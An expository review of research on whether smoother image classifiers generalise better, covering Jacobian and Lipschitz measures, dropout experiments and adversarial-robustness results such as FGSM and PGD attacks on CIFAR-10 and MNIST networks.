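The theorems don't settle whether smoother image classifiers are more accurate in practice, so several groups have trained large collections of networks and compared each network's smoothness with its test accuracy. The results depend on how smoothness is measured. Networks whose class probabilities change little when the pixels change usually have higher test accuracy. But when smoothness is measured by the product of the layers' spectral norms, the ranking from smoothest to least smooth is nearly the reverse of the ranking from most to least accurate.

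### Class probabilities and test accuracy

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly chose widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, one of five activation functions, one of five optimisers, and various learning rates, batch sizes and scales of the initial weights. Their list of settings includes neither dropout nor weight decay. They compared only the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks that classified every training image correctly and the 2,097 CIFAR-100 networks that classified at least 99.9% correctly. Because training accuracy is about 100% for all these networks, the generalisation gap is about equal to the test error.

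Their measure of smoothness uses the probabilities that the network computes from its logits:

1. At a test image, compute the derivative of every class probability with respect to every pixel value.
2. Square these derivatives, add them up and take the square root.
3. Average the result over the test images.

Like the penalty from pixel noise, this average Jacobian norm describes random changes, not the worst case.

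Networks with a smaller norm had smaller generalisation gaps. The same pattern appeared on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in a smaller experiment that varied only width, depth and activation function. Novak and colleagues call the relationship strong, but show it in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient. Their second measure was how often hidden units switched on or off as an image shifted sideways. It did not track the generalisation gap across networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more units that can switch.

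They also compared matched pairs of networks that differed in one respect. True labels, random shifts and flips of the training images, ReLU units and small batches each gave a smaller gap between training and test accuracy and a smaller Jacobian norm than the alternative. Both networks in a pair had the same width and depth, so these cannot explain the differences. The changed setting could still affect smoothness and accuracy separately.

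Smoothness also varied across pixel space. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured the norm along closed curves. On a curve through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose between them, and these changes were larger when the digits belonged to different classes. The norm stayed roughly constant on random curves far from any digit. An average over pixel space would therefore miss how smooth the network is near the training images.

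*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* extends this work to convolutional networks.

 

In this 2020 paper, output sensitivity to random changes in the image predicted the test loss, and dropout and batch normalisation lowered both. Sensitivity predicted the test loss even before training, when the prediction must come from the architecture and the initial weights. The pattern before training may not last, however. In small fully connected networks, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell with depth before training but rose roughly with the square of depth afterwards.

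### The role of confidence

The Jacobian of the probabilities depends on both the slope of the logits and the network's confidence. With two classes, the slope of the probability μ is μ(1−μ) times the slope of the score, the difference between the two logits. The slope of the probability shrinks as the network becomes confident, even if the logits get steeper, and so does the slope of the loss on a correctly classified image.

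Measuring smoothness by the slope of the probabilities can produce a correlation with accuracy even when the logits are equally smooth. Take two networks whose logits have a slope of 1 at every image. The first gives a probability of 0.999 on 90 test images and 0.5 on the other 10, while the second gives 0.999 on 80 and 0.5 on 20. The average slope of the probability is 0.026 for the first network and 0.051 for the second. If each network gets half of its 0.5 images wrong, their test errors are about 5% and 10%, so the second network has about twice the measured sensitivity and twice the error.

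Novak and colleagues mention in a footnote, without showing the results, that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well. Their study is therefore good evidence about the stability of probabilities but weaker evidence about the smoothness of the logits.

The relationship is also irregular for individual images. In the same study, the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. The factor μ(1−μ) explains this. It has the same value at μ = 0.01 and μ = 0.99, so a network's probabilities are as flat when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

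Khromov and Singh found almost no correlation (0.03) between an image's loss and the norm of the logits' Jacobian at that image for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, although misclassified images had high norms more often. This result compares images within one network, so smoother networks could still be more accurate on average.

### Norms of the weights

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values each of batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training each network at a loss of 0.01, so that differences in how well the networks fitted the training data would not drive the results. Repeated runs and further networks trained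 on SVHN brought the total above 10,000 and gave consistent results.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. For example, if three networks have measures of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 5, 9 and 7 points, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation is 0.33.

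A measure can score well overall just by reflecting one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that reflected network depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the scores over all seven settings, which would lower that measure's score to 0.11.

| Measure | All pairs | Average over single settings | Only dropout rate differs |
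|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | -0.54 | -0.43 | -0.76 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | -0.26 | -0.34 | -0.83 |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | -0.52 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | -0.59 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

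The path norm combines the weights along every route from a pixel to a logit. Sharpness measures the smallest change to the weights that raises the training error above 10%. Sharpness did best overall, but it concerns changes to weights, not pixels.

The spectral bound put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Depth contributed heavily to this, and the bound scored -0.91 when only depth varied. Each extra layer adds a factor to the product of spectral norms, while the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps. The product can exceed the observed slopes by many orders of magnitude, so the bound's poor ranking does not show that steeper functions are more accurate. The input Jacobian would have tested that more directly, but the main comparison does not include it.

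The dropout column fits poorly with the idea that dropout works by keeping layer norms small. A higher dropout rate almost always reduced the gap, but tended to come with a larger spectral bound and smaller margins. Jiang and colleagues call the growth in norms unexpected and suggest that dropout may be partly responsible. One possible reason is that dropout slows fitting, so the network needs more updates to reach the same training loss and its weights have longer to grow. Gouk and colleagues found smaller norms with dropout, but they measured different norms and multiplied them by 1-p.

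Other work questions whether any of these rankings is dependable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticised Jiang and colleagues' use of averages and examined 24 measures derived from theirs. Each measure had at least one set of training conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly dependable in 90% of the conditions on SVHN, but none was that dependable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) argued that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

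### Training time and network width

Khromov and Singh tracked lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant during training, mostly in networks without explicit regularisation. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a set of short signals modelled on handwritten digits. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 units, the factors were 40 and 10. The bounds also rose with squared-error loss, so the growth is not limited to losses that reward ever larger logits.

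They report the same trend for larger networks on ImageNet, including a vision transformer. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, so they could compute only the lower bound for the transformer. In the last third of training, ResNet50's lower bound grew roughly with the square root of the number of passes through the data. Luo also derives that the upper bound grows without limit as training nears convergence.

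Within a single training run, accuracy and steepness both increase as the network is trained, so the smoothest network is usually the untrained one, whose accuracy is at chance level.

Across networks of different widths, the relationship is closer to the one that theory suggests. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups. Both bounds rose with width up to about the point where the network could just fit the training set, then fell. The test loss also showed this double descent. Their values for CIFAR-10, from one run per width, show the size of the effect:

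| Width setting | Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The peak is near 50,000 parameters, which is also the number of training images. Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed a similar rise and fall in the lower bound. These results are consistent with the law of robustness, under which larger networks can be smoother.

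The comparison uses test loss, which can change without any change in accuracy. Suppose a two-class network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and 20 incorrectly, always with a difference of 2 between the two logits. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.53. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the network ten times steeper and raises the loss to 4.0, but accuracy stays at 80%. The scale of the logits may therefore explain some of the agreement between steepness and test loss. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared with squared-error loss, whose targets fix the scale of the outputs.

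Two smaller experiments changed smoothness directly. When Khromov and Singh capped the spectral norms, the peaks in both the bounds and the test loss shrank. When they added the lower bound to the training loss, the test loss improved although the upper bound barely changed. Both experiments used small networks on MNIST1D, but they suggest that the slope near the data can matter even when the layer norms do not change.

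### Label noise

A network that memorises wrong labels must change its answer between similar images, so label noise should make it steeper. Khromov and Singh tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of 15 widths and with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose with the amount of noise until there was more than the network could memorise, then fell. Wider networks reached this turning point at higher noise levels, and the widest fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

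A simple case shows why the bound falls. If every label is +1 or -1 at random, regardless of the image, and the network is too small to memorise them, it minimises squared error by outputting 0 everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0. Low steepness can therefore mean that a network has fitted clean data well or that it has failed to fit noisy data. Novak and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping only networks that fitted their training sets, so their correlation does not extend to networks that underfit.

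### Common causes

Jiang and colleagues give two possible explanations for such a correlation. A training setting may change the measure, which then changes the generalisation gap. Alternatively, the setting may directly change both, in which case lowering the measure by some other means would not reduce the gap.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap, once up to two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score among their main measures was 0.054, for sharpness. The spectral bound scored 0.036, and the true gap with 2 points of random noise added scored 0.164. The test ignores the direction of the relationship, so the spectral bound's consistently wrong predictions raise its score. They describe their approach as only a small step towards establishing causes.

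Width is an obvious common cause of smoothness and test accuracy. In Novak and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. They conjecture that large networks have a greater number of smooth solutions, while small ones need extreme weights to fit every image. But width could also improve accuracy in other ways, and a correlation across widths cannot separate these from the effect of smoothness.

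The optimiser and the length of training are harder to hold fixed. Khromov and Singh found much larger Lipschitz bounds with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, than with plain gradient descent. The difference remained when each network had finished training. Adam also moved the weights further from their starting values. Loukas and colleagues give a reason to expect a link between steepness and how far the parameters move. For a given error and learning rate, each update moves the first layer's biases further when the network's output is steeper near the training image. Steepness is therefore related to the path that training takes, and that path may affect accuracy for other reasons.

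Differences in the amount of training data can reverse the expected relationship between smoothness and accuracy. On MNIST1D, the lower bound grew roughly as n^0.37 with the number of training images n, so going from 100 to 4,000 images made the network about four times steeper. More training data also normally improves test accuracy, so among networks trained on different amounts of data, the steeper ones could be more accurate even if smoothness helps at any fixed amount.

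Khromov and Singh also found that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell with stronger dropout or weight decay, but again, either method could improve accuracy for reasons other than smoothness. Adversarial training can even produce networks that are smoother but less accurate on unaltered images.

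## Controlled experiments: smoothness with and without dropout

A controlled experiment trains the same architecture on the same images several times, changing only the dropout rate, and measures the slope of each finished network with dropout off. Differences in slope therefore can't come from common causes such as width or the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues ran ten such comparisons in 2020, and Khromov and Singh ran a series with six dropout rates in 2023. Dropout lowered the measured slope in most cases. In ordinary training, however, the change was far too small to protect against attacks, and part of it may come from smaller logits or slower training.

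### The steepest training image

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with a dropout layer before every residual block and another before the final linear layer. In each run, all these layers used the same dropout rate, either 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 or 0.4. They trained every network for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) with a weight decay of 0.0001. They measured smoothness by the largest Jacobian norm over the images, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

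The lower bound fell as the dropout rate rose. In a second series without dropout, it also fell, with some noise, as weight decay rose from 0 to 0.0025. Khromov and Singh plot these results and describe only their direction, so the experiment supports the claim that dropout reduces the largest slope but provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

In the same paper, the Jacobian norms of residual networks on CIFAR-10 have a long upper tail, meaning the networks are fairly smooth near most images and much steeper near a few. Because a maximum over images depends on a single image, dropout could lower it by flattening the function near those few images, without changing the slope at a typical one.

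The type and placement of dropout also matter. The layers before the blocks used two-dimensional dropout, which switches off whole channels (all the outputs of one filter) instead of single units. Large positive and negative effects within a channel can then cancel without adding to the penalty, as they can within a block under stochastic depth. The first convolution came before any dropout layer, so dropout did not directly penalise its response to the pixels.

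Batch normalisation may account for part of the fall. At test time it divides by standard deviations recorded during training, when dropout was adding noise to the units' inputs. If the noise contributes as much variance as the differences between images, the recorded standard deviation is √2 times too large at test time, and the layer's slope is 29% smaller than it would be with the correct value. This makes the network less steep, but it probably shrinks the margins too.

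### Smoothness under six training methods

Yang and colleagues measured a local Lipschitz constant around each test image:

1. Search within the attack size for the altered image with the largest ratio of output change to pixel change. The output change is the sum of the absolute changes in all outputs, and the pixel change is the largest change to any single pixel value.
2. Run the search like a PGD attack, with ten steps of one fifth of the attack size.
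3. Average the largest ratios over the test images.

The result is the steepest slope found near each image, averaged over images. It is an underestimate whenever the search misses a steeper direction. Its values are not comparable with Khromov and Singh's because the norms differ.

The size of the values indicates that the outputs are logits. Class probabilities can change by at most 2 in total, so if the outputs were probabilities, the ratio of 425.71 for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 would require the whole change to occur within a distance of 0.0047. One step of the search is 0.0062, which is longer than that.

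Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods intended to improve robustness. One is the penalty on the loss gradient. Another, the local-linearity penalty, discourages the loss from curving near each image and also penalises its slope. The other three methods run an attack during training:

- Adversarial training minimises the loss on the attacked images alone.
- Robust self-training (RST) minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss on the attacked images. The original method also uses unlabelled images, which Yang and colleagues left out.
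- TRADES minimises the ordinary loss plus β times a measure of how much the output on the attacked image differs from the output on the original.

TRADES encourages a flat function most directly. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on both an image and its attacked copy. The loss on the copy is 0.51, so adversarial training and RST keep pushing that probability up. The extra term in TRADES, however, is already at its minimum for that output on the original image, because the two outputs agree.

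The table gives results for a ResNet50 on Restricted ImageNet, reduced to 64-by-64-pixel images in nine classes, with an attack size of 0.005. None of these networks used the dropout treatment that Yang and colleagues tested later.

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.47 | 7.89 | 32,229 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 93.44 | 52.62 | 4,796 |
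| TRADES, β = 1 | 92.27 | 79.90 | 2,145 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.51 | 62.14 | 887 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 91.14 | 81.41 | 394 |
| Adversarial training | 90.33 | 82.25 | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 88.92 | 82.13 | 201 |

The smoother networks were generally more robust, but the local Lipschitz constant alone does not determine how well a classifier withstands an attack. The network trained using TRADES with β = 1 had a constant 2.4 times that of the network trained with the gradient penalty, yet its robust accuracy was almost 18 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave nearly equal constants (28.01 for TRADES and 28.53 for the gradient penalty), but robust accuracy was 43.66% with TRADES and 21.32% with the penalty.

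These experiments also suggest that making a classifier smoother does not generally make it more accurate on new images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the constant from 425.71 to 26.23, and test accuracy fell from 93.81% to 83.51%. On MNIST, the effect on accuracy depended on the network. TRADES with β = 6 reduced the constant of a larger convolutional network from 23.06 to 1.36, while accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. For a smaller network, the constant fell from 67.25 to 2.87 and accuracy dropped from 99.20% to 97.54%. The smaller network was smoother with β = 6 than with β = 3 but less robust, at 93.68% compared with 96.66%.

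Yang and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to overfitting. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network resisted the attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. In a separate experiment, they included the test images in training, and robust accuracy came close to 100% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Those networks are useless for classifying new images, but they show that standard architectures can represent a function that is both accurate and robust on these datasets. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout to reduce overfitting.

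### Adding dropout to each method

The dropout experiments used a wide residual network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues trained each network once, without weight decay, and attacked it with ten steps of PGD with a perturbation size of 0.031, or about 8/255. In each table cell, the first number is the result without dropout and the second is with it. "Gap" is the generalisation gap, and the robust gap is that gap under attack.

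SVHN, dropout rate 0.5:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Local Lipschitz constant | Gap (points) | Robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85 → 96.66 | 2.66 → 1.52 | 149.82 → 152.38 | 4.15 → 3.34 | 0.87 → 1.22 |
| Adversarial training | 91.68 → 93.05 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 16.51 → 11.68 | 5.11 → -0.14 | 25.74 → 6.48 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 92.39 → 95.19 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 23.17 → 17.59 | 6.86 → 1.90 | 36.02 → 11.30 |
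| TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85 → 94.00 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 10.15 → 4.99 | 7.48 → 0.48 | 33.33 → 7.91 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83 → 93.46 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 5.20 → 3.30 | 5.35 → 0.45 | 23.88 → 5.97 |

CIFAR-10, dropout rate 0.2:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Local Lipschitz constant | Gap (points) | Robust gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 → 93.87 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 425.71 → 384.48 | 6.19 → 6.13 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
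| Adversarial training | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 26.23 → 31.59 | 16.33 → 14.51 | 49.94 → 44.05 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 83.87 → 85.49 | 41.75 → 40.24 | 23.80 → 34.45 | 15.86 → 14.00 | 43.54 → 33.07 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 14.23 → 12.59 | 47.67 → 35.03 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 14.47 → 11.91 | 42.65 → 26.49 |

The rows for ordinary training are the most direct test of dropout's reputed smoothing effect. On CIFAR-10, dropout lowered the constant by about 10%, but it was still nearly 15 times that of the network trained adversarially without dropout. On SVHN, the constant rose by 2%, even with a dropout rate of 0.5. Robust accuracy stayed at zero on CIFAR-10 and fell from 2.66% to 1.52% on SVHN.

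Dropout had a larger effect with TRADES, lowering the constant by 34% to 51% across the four comparisons and raising robust accuracy by 2.4 to 8.0 points. With adversarial training and RST, dropout lowered the constant on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it raised the constant by 20% for adversarial training and 45% for RST, and robust accuracy fell slightly.

Yang and colleagues write that dropout decreases the local Lipschitz constant of all methods, but it did not do so in three of their ten comparisons: ordinary training on SVHN, and adversarial training and RST on CIFAR-10. Elsewhere in the paper they write, accurately, that dropout often decreases the constant.

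Test accuracy improved in all ten comparisons, including the three in which the network became steeper. For example, accuracy rose from 83.87% to 85.49% with RST on CIFAR-10. Dropout can therefore improve accuracy on new images without lowering this measure of slope.

The gaps suggest that the improvement came from less overfitting. Adding the robust gap to the robust test accuracy gives the robust training accuracy. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.8% with dropout, while robust test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. The dropout network's lower slope may have contributed to the gain, or it may be another result of fitting the training images less closely.

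### Slope and the size of the logits

A lower Lipschitz constant may mean only that the logits are smaller. Scaling all the logits by the same positive factor doesn't change the predicted class, so a regulariser that shrinks them this way will appear to smooth the function even if an attacker must change the image just as much as before to change the prediction.

In a two-class classifier, the margin is the difference between the two logits, and the slope is the rate at which the margin shrinks when the image changes in the direction that reduces it fastest. If the slope is constant near the image, the distance to a change of class is the margin divided by the slope. The table compares a network without dropout with three possible outcomes of adding it.

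| Network | Slope | Margin | Slope ÷ margin | Distance to a change of class | Slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| Dropout halves the logits | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Dropout halves only the slope | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| Dropout halves the slope and quarters the margin | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

All three dropout networks have half the original slope, but one is as easy to attack as before, one is harder and one is easier. The slope divided by the margin distinguishes them. This ratio takes little extra work to compute, because classifying the image already produces the margin. It becomes very large for images near a decision boundary, so its median over correctly classified images is more informative than its average.

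Measuring the slope of the probabilities does not solve the problem. In the table, halving the logits makes the slope of the probability 26 times larger because the network is less confident, although the distance to a change of class is the same. In a small network that Khromov and Singh trained on MNIST1D, the lower bound was much smaller when measured after softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, than before it. Softmax does not change which class has the highest score, so both measurements describe the same decisions and the same adversarial examples.

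Khromov and Singh also found that the same architecture had slightly lower Lipschitz bounds when they trained it with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They suggest that this is because squared error fixes the size of the outputs.

Yang and colleagues report slopes but not margins. Their robust accuracies give an indirect check, because rescaling the logits does not change which attacks could succeed. In nine of their ten dropout comparisons, robust accuracy moved in the opposite direction to the slope. Smaller logits alone could not produce this pattern, so for TRADES at least, some of the fall in slope was probably real smoothing relative to the margins. In the tenth comparison, ordinary training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was zero with and without dropout, so it does not support this interpretation, and a 10% fall in logit size would explain the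 result equally well.

### Slope and the progress of training

Networks become steeper as they train, and dropout slows training. If two networks train for the same number of epochs, the one with dropout may be smoother simply because it has made less progress. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound in the later part of training grew in proportion to the number of epochs raised to the power 0.29. At that rate, stopping after half as many epochs would make the lower bound about 18% smaller. Yang and colleagues used a different measure, so the comparison is rough, but this 18% reduction is larger than the 10% fall they found for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Both of their networks classified all training images correctly, but their training losses could still have differed.

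Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping every network at the same training loss. The spectral bound usually rose with the dropout rate in their networks, but it is a poor guide to the slope near real images. A clear answer would require comparing the Jacobian norms of networks trained with and without dropout to the same training loss.

Luo analyses how training changes the product of the layers' spectral norms, the standard upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In simplified form, the result is

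expected bound = starting bound × e^A × e^B

A adds up the effect of the average weight updates and can be positive or negative. B adds up the effect of the noise from computing each update on a small batch of images and is never negative. Random changes tend to increase a spectral norm. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1. Adding 0.1 to its first diagonal entry raises the norm to 1.1, but subtracting 0.1 leaves it at 1 because the second diagonal entry is still 1, so the two resulting norms average 1.05.

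Luo tested the equations by training a five-layer convolutional network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The equations closely matched the measured bound when training used batch normalisation, mixup or label smoothing. Luo also ran tests with weight decay, adversarial training and dropout at rates of 0.2 and 0.3. These experiments check whether the equations describe training correctly and do not rank the regularisers by smoothness.

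The equations suggest that dropout has two opposing effects. The dropout penalty changes the average update, so it acts through A and may slow the growth of the norms. The random masks add noise to the updates, so they can increase B. This noise matters most late in training, when the average update is close to zero. In Luo's 1,766-epoch run without regularisation, noise typically contributed about a tenth as much as the average update, but its contribution persisted to the end, and the bound showed no sign of levelling off. Dropout might therefore lower the upper bound early in training and raise it later. This would fit Jiang and colleagues' larger spectral bounds, but Luo's equations do not establish which effect is stronger.

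In another of Luo's experiments, on MNIST, multiplying all gradients by a factor below 1 reduced the upper bound, and smaller factors reduced it further. Luo used plain gradient descent, so this is the same as lowering the learning rate. A change to training can therefore produce smaller norms just by slowing learning, without otherwise favouring smooth functions.

Experiments with label noise show how much the choice of measure and training schedule can affect the results. Luo's upper bound fell steadily as the share of wrong MNIST labels increased, whereas Khromov and Singh's lower bound on CIFAR-10 rose at first. Khromov and Singh trained their networks for at least 1,000 epochs, which gave them time to memorise the wrong labels.

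Training progress also complicates the bound that Loukas and colleagues prove for dropout networks. The bound depends on how far the first layer's biases move late in training, which reflects the error as well as the slope. If dropout doubles the error on a training image but halves the slope, the biases move as far as they would without dropout. Comparing these movements with and without dropout would therefore reveal a difference in slope only after correcting for the error.

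### Missing controls

Besides margins and equal training loss, the experiments leave several things uncontrolled:

- **Repeated runs.** Yang and colleagues trained each network once, so the 2% rise on SVHN could easily be chance. Luo found that changing the order of the training images had a negligible effect on the upper bound over five runs. Those runs all started from the same weights, however, and different starting weights might matter more.
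- **Dropout rates and layers.** Yang and colleagues used one rate per dataset. Adversarial training and RST became smoother with dropout on SVHN and steeper on CIFAR-10, and either the images or the rates could be responsible. Khromov and Singh tried six rates but only one arrangement of dropout layers, with none on the pixels, where the derivations predict the most direct effect.
- **Other regularisers.** Khromov and Singh kept weight decay on in their dropout runs, while Yang and colleagues left it out. Neither group varied dropout and weight decay together, so it is unclear whether dropout still makes a difference when weight decay is strong.
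- **Architectures.** Both groups used residual convolutional networks for these comparisons. Vision transformers and stochastic depth, which are more typical of current practice, need their own tests.
- **ImageNet scale.** Because of the cost of measuring Jacobian norms over all of ImageNet, researchers use samples. For a ResNet18, Khromov and Singh found that random samples of 50,000 images gave a maximum 21% too low on average, and samples of 200,000 gave one 10.5% too low. A comparison that measured the two networks on different samples could show a difference of 10% where none exists, so both need the same images.

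## Attack experiments: how dropout networks fare against adversarial examples

Smaller gradients protect a classifier only if they force an attacker to change an image more to cause a mistake. Attack experiments test this directly by searching for changes that cause mistakes. Dropout during training made little difference in most of these experiments. Dropout at test time seemed to protect classifiers well in 2018, but most of that protection disappeared once researchers used attacks that accounted for the randomness.

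Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks can misclassify images very close to a training image. Many computer vision methods assume that a good classifier won't do this, since tiny changes don't alter what a picture shows. One of the networks the team attacked was AlexNet, whose designers had trained it with a dropout rate of 0.5 in two layers. In a random sample of 64 images, changes averaging 0.0065 per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), or less than two of the 255 brightness steps, were enough to make it choose a wrong class.

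Stronger regularisation could make a classifier harder to fool, but also less accurate. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1 increased the change needed to fool it on every training image from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They computed image changes that fooled a network trained on the first half, then enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel. A network trained on the second half misclassified 43% of images with these changes, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Adversarial examples therefore do not result only from a network's particular training set, so reducing overfitting need not remove them.

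### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare pockets scattered densely through pixel space. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the simpler explanation that networks behave too much like linear functions, in which tiny changes to many pixels can add up.

Suppose a linear score over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has an average absolute weight of 0.02. An attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Each change raises the score by only about 0.0006 on average, but together they raise it by 1.93. In general, an attack of size ε on n pixel values with average absolute weight m moves the score by εmn.

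By spreading the weights, dropout can help against L2 attacks without helping against the L-infinity attacks that most experiments use. In the earlier example of linear regression with two features equal to 1, dropout favoured the weights (1, 1) over (2, 0), which reduced the L2 norm of the slope from 2 to 1.41. But the effect of an L-infinity attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both cases.

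Goodfellow and colleagues used the explanation to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which is equivalent to a single PGD step of the full permitted size. They tested it on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.25, mainly against maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Error under the one-step attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 99.9 |
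| Maxout network | 89.4 |
| Maxout network trained with random changes of fixed size to every pixel | 86.2 |
| Maxout network trained with uniform random noise | 90.4 |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1 |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9 |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" states that generic regularisers such as dropout do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. The evidence for this is indirect, because the paper does not compare matched networks with and without dropout. Its maxout networks were trained with dropout and still failed on adversarial examples. Dropout is usually explained as adding random noise during training or as averaging many networks, and neither of these helped much when tested separately.

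The 17.9% figure comes from the same kind of attack that the network was trained on, and a stronger attack would probably raise it. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) found that PGD consistently did more damage than the one-step method under the same limits on MNIST.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region where the same units are on. The paper reports that an image and its adversarial copy usually lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity near an image. It is weaker evidence against the sum above, because the slope may change only slightly between regions, and the small effects can then still add up.

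### Dropout during training

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, made the comparison that Goodfellow and colleagues left out. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with several dropout rates and attacked them with the one-step method, once with dropout off and once with it on. In both cases, the dropout networks were no more robust than the network trained without dropout, whose accuracy fell from 89.8% on unaltered images to 56.4% when every pixel value could change by 2 of the 256 brightness levels. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 70.9% under an attack of the same size, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 75.0%. One-step attacks are easy to resist, so dropout's failure to help against them is strong evidence against using it as a defence.

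*Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (*Entropy*, 2023) did find a benefit. The experiment used 100 very small networks for each dropout rate, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, trained on MNIST until they reached at least 96% accuracy. The attack was again the one-step method. Robustness meant accuracy averaged over seven attack sizes from 0 to 0.3, so accuracy on unaltered images made up a seventh of the average. A dropout rate of 0.05 improved this average by an amount the paper calls small, and higher rates made the networks less robust.

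With 20 hidden units, a dropout rate of 0.05 switches off one unit on average, and in 36% of cases it switches off none. The networks barely overfitted at any dropout rate, so less overfitting is unlikely to explain the improvement. The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract and describes dropout as a weak driver of robustness.

Such a small effect could well disappear under an attack with more steps. The one-step method uses only the gradient at the original image. If dropout makes the function curve more between the image and the edge of the permitted region, that gradient becomes less reliable, and the attack fails more often even though some permitted change would still cause a misclassification. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can adjust to the curvature.

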